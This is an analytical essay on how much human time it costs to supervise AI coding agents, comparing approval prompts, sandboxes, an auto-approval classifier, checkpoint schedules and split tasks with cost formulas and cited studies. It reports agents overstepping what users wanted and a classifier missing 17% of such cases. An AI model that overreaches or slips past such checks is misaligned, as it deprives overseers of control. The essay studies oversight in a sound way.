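Approvals rarely remove the need for a review, though. A person can approve 160 sensible steps and still get a program that does the wrong thing. A review doesn't replace approvals either, because some harm never appears in the finished work. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent reading a file and exposing secrets, which leaves no trace in the code. An office that needs both protections pays for the review either way, so its extra cost over the gated agent is again the cost of the prompts.

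### What users do with the choice

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how people respond to these costs but doesn't measure them. It uses whole sessions from Claude Code and individual actions from the company's API, which other firms use to build on its models.

The first part measures turns, each running from when the agent starts working until it stops for any reason. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, while the longest turns nearly doubled in length. They grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed, along with better models. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. This may be partly because the number of users doubled between then and mid-February, and people may also have gone back from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

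Users auto-approve more as they gain experience, but they also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring and intervening. But they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

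The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses Claude Code sessions from real users, finds that users interrupted more often than the agent asked, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns compared with 3.0% to 3.2%. After about 46% of prompts, users also corrected the agent once its turn was over. Much of the supervision in these sessions therefore happens between turns and is left out of a count of permission prompts.

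Most relevant to task length, human involvement on the API drops from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Under the linear count, the overhead of approval is 5.6% on long and short tasks alike, so the count doesn't support Anthropic's suggestion that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. If the suggestion is right, the overhead must grow faster than the number of steps, perhaps because users have to look back through the history or stay present, or users may have limited patience for clicking.

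The other explanation, that complex tasks come more from experienced users, doesn't require approving every step to be more burdensome on long tasks. The data can't distinguish the two explanations because Anthropic can't see how experienced API users are. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers grant varies much more between developers than between kinds of development work, which fits the experience explanation better.

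The figures also cover only one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the complexity and human involvement, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both 87% and 67% are upper bounds. Agents that take many steps are overrepresented because the sample consists of individual actions. Complexity is only a rough stand-in for task length.

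Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is one sign that more freedom went with better results. But better models would explain both changes, so it isn't an estimate of the autonomy premium.

### Fewer prompts and better ones

Sandboxing reduces prompts by limiting what the agent can access and letting it work freely within those limits. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the operating system confines the agent's commands to certain folders and approved internet servers, and the agent asks only when it needs something outside them. Staff who used this saw 84% fewer prompts. The same reduction would cut the 160 prompts on the 8-hour task in the running example to about 26.

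The person could then take the time to read them. Twenty-six prompts at 33 seconds each take 14 minutes, about half as long as 160 hurried ones. But sandboxes can block legitimate work such as test suites and builds, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox lead users to turn it off.

Another option is to have a second model approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system where reading files and editing inside the project need no approval, and a classifier judges riskier actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to allow an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

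The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by company staff. At that rate, 160 actions would cause fewer than one false block on average. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says the classifier is much better than having no checks, but doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

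The classifier compares much better with ordinary human review. In the experiment with paid testers, humans approved most of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them and performed equally well throughout long sessions. Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's business users who adopted the mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but this may be partly because keener users are more likely to adopt it.

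These results weaken the link between gating and task length. If software handles most approvals, the human cost is close to zero on both tasks in the running example, and the only remaining premium over a gated agent is the cost of the occasional wrong block. The system is also no longer strictly a gated agent, because a person no longer approves every step.

Standing rules are a third option, and they did worse than expected. A second group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never allow" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting things and reading private information. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but, including setup time, saved only about 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 lost. Setting the rules takes a fixed amount of time, so, like a review at the end, it adds proportionally more to short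 tasks.

People who set rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

Approval time may fall by a smaller percentage than the number of prompts. In a third group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the person. These participants took 120 seconds, 22 seconds less than those who approved everything, an average of under 3 seconds for each prompt removed. The model had removed mostly easy prompts, and the remaining ones took 12 seconds each. For the same reason, sandboxing's 84% cut in prompts probably saves less than 84% of the time.

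Better approval prompts help even if people see just as many of them. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown a short description, 43% when also shown the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when shown the original instructions and a full log. Linking the request to the relevant earlier steps reduced this to 24%, but the improvement over the full log could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

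The subject of an approval prompt may matter more than its layout. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the gap exists because plans are easier to disagree with, but users probably also think more about a few questions at well-chosen points than about 160 small ones. The next section covers such questions.

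Zhong and colleagues replace most prompts with an undo function. Their filesystem keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and saves earlier versions so the agent can reverse its mistakes. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and corrected the damage in eight, and the system held the changes in the other three for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without the system, but needed fewer user interactions with it. The system can't undo a password leak, so it still requires the user's approval before an agent opens sensitive files.

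## Choosing how often to check during a long task

Claude Code's users reject far more of its plans than of its single actions, so a person's attention may do more good at a few checkpoints, where they review the work so far and can send it back, than spread over 160 prompts. One early mistake can spoil hours of later work if there are too few checkpoints, but too many use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

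### The cost of one segment

Suppose a person divides a task into segments of $s$ task-hours, with a checkpoint at the end of each. The agent has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the simplest failure model described earlier, so it completes a segment without a fatal error with probability $e^{-\lambda s}$. The person reviews each segment in $r$ minutes and always recognises a fatal error, in which case the agent redoes the segment from the last checkpoint. Running the agent adds $a$ human minutes per task-hour, which covers answering its questions and the computing bill (converted into minutes at the person's wage).

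Each attempt at a segment costs $as + r$ minutes, and the agent needs $e^{\lambda s}$ attempts on average, so a finished segment costs $(as + r)\,e^{\lambda s}$. A task of length $L$ has $L/s$ segments, which gives a total of

$$C(s) = L\left(a + \frac{r}{s}\right)e^{\lambda s}.$$

Longer segments spread the review time over more work, which shrinks $r/s$, but they also make each attempt more likely to fail. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a\lambda s^2 + r\lambda s - r = 0$, and the best interval is

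$$s^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 + \frac{4r}{a\lambda}} - \frac{r}{a}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{r}{a\lambda}}.$$

The approximation holds when errors are rare. It implies that quadrupling either the review time or the time horizon only doubles the best interval between checks.

In the running example, the unattended agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, so $\lambda$ is 0.173 per hour. We assume a review takes 5 minutes and running the agent costs 2 human minutes per task-hour. The table shows the 8-hour task for this agent, and its last column shows the same task for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

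| Equal segments | Chance that an attempt passes | Expected reviews | Human minutes, 4-hour horizon | Human minutes, 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (check at the end) | 25% | 4.0 | 84 | 24 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 | 52 | 28 |
| 3 | 63% | 4.8 | 49 | 32 |
| 4 | 71% | 5.7 | 51 | 37 |
| 8 | 84% | 9.5 | 67 | 57 |
| 16 | 92% | 17.4 | 105 | 97 |

With a single check at the end, the agent has to do the whole task four times on average before one attempt passes. Checking after each of three segments cuts the agent's work from 32 task-hours to about 13 and increases the person's reviews from four to fewer than five. The exact formula gives a best interval of 2.7 hours, which is close to three segments. The approximation gives 3.8 hours, or two segments, and adds only 3 minutes. Anything from two to five segments is within 10% of the best.

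### The same problem in supercomputers

Engineers who run long computing jobs face almost the same choice. Their programs periodically save enough information to avoid restarting from the beginning after a crash, and the classic treatment of how often to save is Young's *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*, from 1974. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives his rule again:

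$$T_c = \sqrt{2\,T_f\,T_s},$$

where $T_f$ is the average time between failures and $T_s$ is the time one save takes. People often call it the Young-Daly rule, because Daly later refined it.

In the running example, the average time to a fatal error is $1/\lambda$, or 5.8 hours, and a review costs as much as running the agent for $r/a$, or 2.5 hours. Young's rule would put the checks 5.4 hours apart, about twice the best interval. Part of the difference comes from the 2 under the square root, which is there because a crash stops a program at once, on average halfway through an interval, and so wastes half an interval of work. An agent that makes a fatal error usually carries on to the end of the segment, which wastes all of it. Computer programs can also carry on after an error when data are corrupted without warning, and Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) worked out the best interval for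 programs that must run a separate verification to find such errors.

The rest of the difference comes from treating errors as rare. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), a blog summary of Daly's work, explains that Young's approximation becomes less accurate as the time between failures shrinks towards the checkpoint interval. Daly's correction keeps total running time within 0.2% of the minimum. A supercomputer may run for many intervals between crashes, but an agent with a 4-hour horizon fails every few hours, so the exact formula is worth the extra algebra.

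### When a check before the end pays

Adding one check at the midpoint lowers the cost when

$$2^{L/(2T_{50})} > \frac{aL + 2r}{aL + r}.$$

The right side is always below 2, so a midpoint check is worthwhile whenever the task is at least twice as long as the agent's 50% horizon, whatever the review time and running cost. The 8-hour task is exactly twice as long as the 4-hour horizon. With the assumed costs, a midpoint check on this task is worthwhile until the agent's horizon reaches 13 hours, when the task is about 0.6 times as long as the horizon. On the 30-minute task, the check is worthwhile only if the horizon is below 17 minutes.

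How often to check therefore depends mostly on task length divided by the agent's horizon, though review time shifts the threshold at which an extra check is worthwhile. This counts against claim (b), that the autonomy premium grows with task length. Compared with a gated agent that stops for review at the midpoint and again at the end, an unattended agent reviewed only at the end saves 5 minutes of human time on the 30-minute task but wastes 32 minutes on the 8-hour task. If the agent's horizon were 40 hours, the unattended agent would save 4 minutes on the 8-hour task.

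An office may still need checks in the middle of a day's work, even though METR's estimates for the strongest models of 2026 are near or above 13 hours. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer, so a task that takes an employee 8 hours could be several times as long on METR's scale and well above the threshold.

### A test on GPT-6 Astra

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law for a model working through a chain of steps. Each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and the system verifies the work every $k$ steps and redoes any rejected segment. The cost formula is the one above, with $k$ in place of $s$, one model call as the unit of cost, and $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ as the hazard rate.

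The test gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps. Each step multiplied a number by a constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits, so one wrong step made every later result wrong. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, giving a 50% horizon of about 14 steps. Without checks, it finished 51 of 100 new chains correctly, compared with a forecast of 45.

A program then checked the segments without error, and Zhao and colleagues counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. They forecast that the total number of calls would be lowest when checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, and the measurements agreed each time. The agreement for checks counted as 16 calls is partly luck, since the law predicts totals within 1% of each other for checking every 8 steps and every 16 steps. In a further test on 100 new chains, a rule they had fixed beforehand led them to check every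 four steps, the policy with the lowest total that met their target of at most 10% failures. One chain failed, and the average total was 25.2 model calls, exactly as forecast.

These experiments show that the law predicts costs well when checks are perfect and segments can be redone. They don't test human review, because a program did the checking and the cost of each check was assumed. The model's error rate also varied sharply from one step to another, which violates one of the law's premises. But Zhao and colleagues prove that if the hazard rate always stays between two bounds, the expected cost stays between the costs that the law gives for those bounds.

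That helps an office that doesn't know its agent's horizon precisely. METR's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two either way, so the 4-hour horizon in the example might really be 2 hours or 8. With three segments, the 8-hour task would then take 78 minutes of human time if the horizon is 2 hours and 39 if it is 8. Both figures are less than 10% above those for the best possible schedules, 71 and 37 minutes. With a single check at the end, the task would take 336 minutes of human time if the horizon is 2 hours and 42 if it is 8. An office that is unsure should therefore include a few checks.

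### How people find the mistake

In the segment formula, the agent redoes everything since the last checkpoint, but people often find the faulty step and have the agent restart from there. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. The agents' work was easy to check only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked.

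Most of them handled errors in the same four stages. They checked whether the final screen matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they read through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent what to change, and waited while it redid the work from that step on. Zhou and colleagues call this the confirmation-diagnosis-correction-redo pattern.

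They turned the pattern into a method for placing checkpoints. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step $i$, and let $V(i)$ be the shortest expected time to finish from there. If the next check comes after step $j$, the expected time is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\Big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\Big].$$

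Here $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the chance that steps $i+1$ to $j$ are all correct, and $P_m$ is the chance that the first mistake among them is at step $m$. If the first mistake is at step $m$, the person inspects each step up to $m$, the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$, and only the steps before $m$ count as verified. $V(i)$ is the smallest $T(i,j)$ over all choices of $j$. A dynamic program finds the best next check from every position by working backwards from the last step.

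Unlike the segment formula, this method lets each step have its own success rate and costs. In one simulation of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues gave four consecutive steps a 75% success rate and the others 90% or 95%, and the program put more checks around the weak steps. They also suggest updating the success rates as the agent works, so that a new agent gets frequent checks at first and longer gaps between them if it performs well.

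In a test of the method, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game. The agents took 8 to 16 steps per task. Each person did every kind of task once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, with the mistake in the same place both times. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

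The saving from checkpoints depended almost entirely on where the mistake was. They saved about 29% when the mistake came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. A late mistake leaves little work to redo, so the checks before it were wasted.

The times include waiting for the agent, which made up 78% of the average task time. Checkpoints shortened diagnosis by 17%, but diagnosis took only about 22 seconds on average, so at least 30 of the 36 seconds saved must have been waiting time. People also spent more time on confirmations. An office that counts only the time people spend paying attention may therefore save much less than 13.54%, or nothing.

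The experiment also compared the calculated schedule only with a check at the end, so evenly spaced checks might have done just as well with real people. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues did compare their schedules with randomly placed checks. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, but the step success rates that Zhou and colleagues used imply that about a third of runs would contain none. The extra mistakes made checking look somewhat more useful than it would be with an agent that had those success rates.

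Each task took only about four minutes on average, but the tasks can be compared with the 8-hour task by the ratio of task length to the agent's 50% horizon. With those success rates, the tasks were 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the simulated agents' horizons, measured in steps, so a middle check could be expected to be worthwhile. The number of checks also depended on this ratio in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. On a 16-step task, the program checked nearly every step if each had a success rate of 70% or less. The number of checks dropped quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the one at the end remained. At 99%, the task was 0.23 times as long as the horizon, close to the ratio of 0.2 for the 8-hour task and the 40-hour horizon, where a single check was also best.

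### Reviews that grow with the work

Five minutes is an optimistic estimate for reviewing 2.7 hours of skilled work. If a review takes some fixed time plus an amount proportional to the segment's length, the proportional part is added to the running cost $a$ in the formula, which shortens the best interval. Zhao and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which review time is purely proportional to the segment's length, so short reviews waste nothing and the best interval is a single step.

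If a review takes 5 minutes plus a tenth of the time the work would take a person, as in the last section, the 8-hour task needs five segments and 117 minutes of human time, compared with 276 for one check at the end. If a review instead takes 5 minutes plus 27% of the time needed to do the work, the average from GDPval, the best schedule has seven segments and takes about 220 minutes. A single check at the end, with a complete rerun after each failure, would then take ten hours of human time, longer than doing the task by hand.

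On this task, the person lost 10 minutes by using the agent when they checked only once and redid failed work by hand. With checkpoints, the agent saved them more than four hours, so whether an agent is worth using on long tasks can depend on how often someone checks it.

So far, each review has covered only the work since the last check. If the reviewer has to reread the whole draft every time, later reviews take longer and equal gaps are no longer best. Luo and Ding studied this case in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (July 2026). In their model, an agent writes a draft in stages without knowing everything the person wants, and it drifts further from those wishes with each stage since the last review. They prove that, for a fixed number of reviews, the gaps should never shrink as the work goes on, so the reviews tend to come early. The best gaps are nearly equal if rereading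 takes almost no effort, but all the reviews should come at the very start if that effort rises steeply enough with the draft's length.

Two experiments tested six checking schedules on work with ten stages. In one, language models wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and in the other, models built ten web pages. Models also played the reviewer, who knew what the person wanted, and the judge, who scored the results from 1 to 10.

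| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Score, related work | Score, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

The scores don't support any particular uneven spacing. On the related-work sections, all five schedules with reviews scored about the same, given standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. On the web pages, where the standard errors were at least 0.2, the nearly even schedule scored about as well as the best uneven one. Luo and Ding call that schedule uniform, but its gaps of 2, 3 and 3 never shrink, so it also fits their principle, and only the last schedule doesn't.

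On the related-work sections, the late reviews in that last schedule required three and a half times as much reading as the three earliest ones. On the web pages, the late schedule took the most reviewing effort and scored more than a point below the best schedule. These results suggest that a person with time for only a few reviews shouldn't leave them all until late, though the reviewers were models and it is unknown whether people behave like them.

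### Reviews that miss mistakes

Real reviewers also approve bad work. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, people failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In two of these, a hotel booking was arguably wrong but defensible. In the other three, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the agent first went wrong.

Suppose the reviewer in the running example approves 20% of faulty segments, and that nobody catches an approved mistake later. With one check at the end, 37.5% of the finished 8-hour tasks would be wrong. This share is high because the agent fails three times for every success, which gives the reviewer many chances to approve faulty work. Splitting the task into three segments and checking each one lowers the share to 28%, and using eight segments lowers it to 26%. More checks can't lower it much further, because every mistake still has a 20% chance of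 being approved.

Reviewing more carefully helps more than checking more often. If the reviewer approved only 10% of faulty segments, three checks would leave 16% of finished tasks wrong, far fewer than eight careless checks would. Checking more often may also make each check less careful, since attention faded over a session in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

Zhao and colleagues work out when a second reviewer could help. Requiring several approvals makes accepted work more reliable if each reviewer approves faulty work less often than sound work. But each extra reviewer also rejects some good segments, which the agent must then redo. A second reviewer also helps less if some mistakes look right to everyone, because both reviewers miss them.

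### Actions nobody can undo

The formula assumes that the agent can go back to the last checkpoint. It can restore a saved version of a file, but it can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. Keeping too few saved versions can also make a mistake permanent. Aupy and colleagues warn that computers can store only a limited number of checkpoints, so if an error goes unnoticed for long enough, every remaining copy may already contain it. An agent's user would face the same problem if the agent made a mistake in the first hour, the user noticed it in the seventh, and all the saved versions were made after the mistake.

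Suppose the agent in the example emails customers five hours into the 8-hour task, and the last check was at 2 hours 40 minutes. The chance that it has gone wrong since then is 33%. If a wrong email takes an hour to fix, the expected loss is 20 minutes, so a five-minute check just before sending is worthwhile whatever the regular checkpoint schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest making such checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Where the task allows it, the agent could instead hold its emails until the next checkpoint, which avoids an extra check.

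### A hazard rate that falls

If the hazard rate falls, as in the Weibull model with a shape of 0.6, the value of checkpoints depends on why it falls. The agent may become safer as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the early decisions are the hardest, and stay safer after a check. Or each new segment may start with the high early risk of a new task, since the agent has to take in new instructions and become familiar with the task again.

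| Equal segments, 8-hour task | Constant hazard (minutes) | Hazard falls over the whole task | Hazard restarts with each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 52 | 45 | 52 |
| 3 | 49 | 44 | 53 |
| 8 | 67 | 64 | 76 |

If the hazard keeps falling over the whole task, checks should come early. With three segments, the best times are about 1 hour 50 minutes and 4 hours 40 minutes into the task, besides the check at the end. But this saves less than a minute over evenly spaced checks. If the hazard restarts with each segment, two segments are best and save only 8 minutes over a single check. METR's data can't show which pattern is right.

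### Failures that repeat

All these figures assume that a failed segment has the same chance of success on the next attempt. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest otherwise, and rerunning an agent on a task that it always fails would only produce more failures to review. Suppose instead that the person does every failed segment by hand, which takes the full length of the segment. On the 8-hour task with the 4-hour horizon, a single check at the end would then take 381 minutes of human time, and three segments would take 209. The best schedule, with about eleven segments of roughly 45 minutes each, would take 128.

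An office can tell which case applies to its work by recording how often second attempts succeed. If most do, checking every two or three hours is enough for this agent. If few do, the office should check several times as often, unless the person checking can find the faulty step and tell the agent how to fix it, as the people in Zhou and colleagues' study usually did.

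## Splitting a long task into short AI calls

If a person has to check the work every 45 minutes anyway, the AI may not need to run as an agent between checks. The person could divide the task into pieces, give the AI each piece in a single call, check each answer, and combine the answers. For a small program, the first call might define the data format, the second write the code that imports the data, and the third write tests for that code. In each call, the AI has only the task information in the prompt, so the person copies the finished data format into the prompt for the import code.

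This design is bounded because the person decides the course of the work and the AI fills in the pieces. If it did as well as an agent on long tasks, an office could keep people in control of them with little loss, and claim (b), that the autonomy premium grows with task length, would not hold for this design.

### Sixteen pieces of half an hour

The bounded design in the running example has a 50% horizon of 1 hour. Under a constant hazard rate it completes a 30-minute piece 71% of the time. The chance that all sixteen pieces of the 8-hour task are right at the first attempt is

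$$\left(2^{-1/2}\right)^{16} = 2^{-8} \approx 0.4\%.$$

Splitting the task does not by itself change the design's chance of completing it, because the pieces add up to the same eight hours of risk.

Checking each piece greatly reduces the number of calls. A person who checks only the joined result, and starts again whenever it is wrong, needs 256 rounds on average, or more than 4,000 calls. A person who checks each piece repeats only the failed ones, so each piece takes 1.4 attempts on average and the whole task takes about 23 calls. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if each of $n$ steps fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and a perfect check follows every attempt, the expected number of attempts is $n/(1-\varepsilon)$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. A 16-hour task would take about 45 calls with these checks, and would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of coming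 out right without them.

Reviewers miss some mistakes, which hurts this design more than it hurts an agent with a longer horizon. If the reviewer approves 20% of faulty pieces, about 8% of approved pieces are wrong, and 72% of finished tasks contain at least one wrong piece. That share was 28% for the 4-hour agent with three checkpoints in the last section, because that agent makes fewer mistakes for the reviewer to miss.

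Also checking larger sections of the joined work would catch some of these mistakes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a 1,020-step chain where the model gets 5% of steps wrong. An imperfect check, which takes little compute, approves 1% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, while a perfect check of a longer segment takes the equivalent of two model calls. Using only the perfect check takes the equivalent of 1.81 model calls per step, and running only the imperfect check, twice per step, takes 1.63. Combining one imperfect check per step with a perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41.

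### The person's time

The computing for 23 calls costs very little, but the person also has to write up each piece, check every attempt and join the results. Suppose each piece takes 3 minutes to write up and 2 to join to the rest. As in the last section, a check takes 5 minutes, and running the AI costs the equivalent of 2 human minutes per task-hour. Sixteen pieces then take 48 minutes to write up, 113 to check and 32 to join. Running costs add the equivalent of 23 minutes, for a total of 216, which is less than half the time the person would need to do the task by hand.

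Half an hour isn't the best length for a piece, though. Longer pieces fail more often but need less splitting and joining. The last column of the table assumes instead that a check takes 5 minutes plus a tenth of the piece's length.

| Pieces | Chance that a call succeeds | Expected calls | Human minutes, 5-minute checks | Human minutes, checks that grow with the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 16 | 164 | 356 |
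| 6 | 40% | 15 | 146 | 267 |
| 9 | 54% | 17 | 158 | 247 |
| 16 | 71% | 23 | 216 | 284 |
| 32 | 84% | 38 | 369 | 426 |

If each check takes 5 minutes, the best split is six 80-minute pieces. An unattended agent, checked once at the end and rerun after each failure, takes 84 minutes of human time on the same task, 62 minutes less than the split calls. On the 30-minute task, which needs no splitting, the agent saves 2 minutes. The saving grows about thirtyfold while the task gets sixteen times longer, as claim (b) predicts.

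When checking time grows with the length of the piece, the result reverses. Splitting the eight-hour task into nine pieces takes 247 minutes, while the unattended agent takes 276 because the person has to review eight hours' work each time it fails. The agent still saves about 3 minutes on the 30-minute task, so its premium is positive there and negative on the eight-hour task.

A gated agent that stops at well-chosen checkpoints does better than either split calls or an unattended agent, at 49 minutes with the short checks and 117 with the longer ones. It needs fewer reviews than the split calls because it makes fewer mistakes, and it wastes less work than the unattended agent. On these assumptions, an office that has a capable agent gains more from adding checkpoints than from replacing the agent with single calls. Splitting is mainly useful to an office that has no such agent or doesn't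 want the AI to take actions.

The split design may also take longer. When each piece builds on the one before, the next call can't start until the person has checked the previous answer. If the person takes five minutes to notice each answer, sixteen pieces add more than an hour of waiting.

### Does every piece start from scratch?

One argument says that splitting makes success less likely. In the Weibull model, an agent that has got through the first few hours of a task is safer in the next one. A fresh call for each piece throws that safety away and starts again at the high early risk. The 4-hour agent with a Weibull shape of 0.6 completes the 8-hour task 35% of the time. It completes a 30-minute task 82% of the time, but it gets sixteen of them right in a row only 4% of the time. In general, if $S$ is the chance of completing the whole task and $k$ is the shape, then $n$ equal pieces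 all succeed with probability

$$S_{\text{split}} = S^{\,n^{1-k}}.$$

With sixteen pieces and a shape parameter of 0.6, the exponent is about 3, so splitting the task lowers the agent's chance of success to roughly that of completing the whole task three times in a row.

Even if this is right, it counts only against splitting without checks. With a perfect check on each piece, the agent needs 19.5 half-hour attempts, or about 10 task-hours of work, while repeating the whole task until it succeeds takes 23 task-hours.

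The argument also assumes that the risk of failure really falls while the agent works. As an earlier section showed, an even mix of hard tasks (with a half-life of 1.5 hours) and easy ones (16 hours) can produce a similar curve. In that example, the agent completes 37% of 8-hour tasks and 89% of 30-minute tasks. Someone who raises the 89% to the sixteenth power would expect sixteen unchecked 30-minute pieces to all succeed only 14% of the time.

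That calculation is wrong because the pieces of one task aren't a random sample of half-hour tasks. A hard task splits into sixteen hard pieces, and the chance that all of them succeed is 2.5%. For an easy task, which splits into sixteen easy pieces, the chance is 71%. Both figures match the success rates of the whole tasks, so splitting leaves the average at 37%. This holds only if the pieces are as hard or easy as the task they come from, which seems likely when the difficulty comes from, for example, a badly documented program that every piece has to deal with.

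An office can tell which explanation fits its own work by counting failures per task. If every piece starts from scratch, an 8-hour task has about three failed first attempts among its sixteen pieces, and the number varies only by chance. If the tasks are a mix of hard and easy, the hard ones have about three and the easy ones usually have none.

### Experiments with split tasks

*Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024), an early example from security testing, tested agents on hacking challenges, many of them too hard for the agents of the time, and added subtasks that break each challenge into intermediate steps. Without the subtasks, agents using the best models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only challenges that human teams finished in 11 minutes or less. Those models are long out of date, but the method shows a problem with any test of splitting. Whoever writes the steps must already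 know a route to the answer, so the steps reveal part of the solution, and the score partly reflects the writer's knowledge. An office that splits its own tasks gives the AI the same help, which takes an expert's time.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme experiment, in which a system called MAKER, built mainly by researchers at the IT company Cognizant, made over a million dependent steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost never with more.

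MAKER makes a separate call for every move. Each call receives only the information it needs for that move, and returns the move along with what the next call has to know. Other calls answer the same question independently until one answer is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. The system also throws away answers that show signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, because a call that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes too. If a call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

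$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 moves on its own. With a margin of three votes, its chance of finishing all the moves is 34%. With a margin of four, the chance is 99%, using about four calls per move. If the model gets 10% of moves wrong, a margin of eight gives a 98% chance, using about ten calls per move. These figures assume that the calls make mistakes independently.

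Meyerson and colleagues consider the objection that a million calls create a million points of failure. They reply that a single long call also becomes less likely to be right as it gets longer, partly because the model has to work with more and more of its own earlier text. Their more important reply is that small steps allow each error to be corrected before it spreads, which is also why checked pieces succeed in the running example. Here votes do the checking instead of a person, and relatively small models were good enough.

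Several features of the puzzle make this possible, and few office jobs have them. Two correct answers to the same step are identical, so a program can count votes, whereas two good paragraphs almost never match word for word. The right answer also has to be more common than any wrong one, so voting could not solve the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. The steps were fixed in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good way to split a task. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and use it only to test whether models can carry out many steps reliably. MAKER is therefore evidence about carrying out a known plan, but not much evidence about long jobs where making the plan is most of the difficulty.

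Voting also takes many more calls than using a check that can recognise a right answer. In a small trial on the 16-step arithmetic chains from the last section, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra answer every step 15 times and took the most common answer. All six chains came out right, but each took 240 calls. Checking every four steps with a program and redoing faulty segments took the equivalent of about 25 calls per chain.

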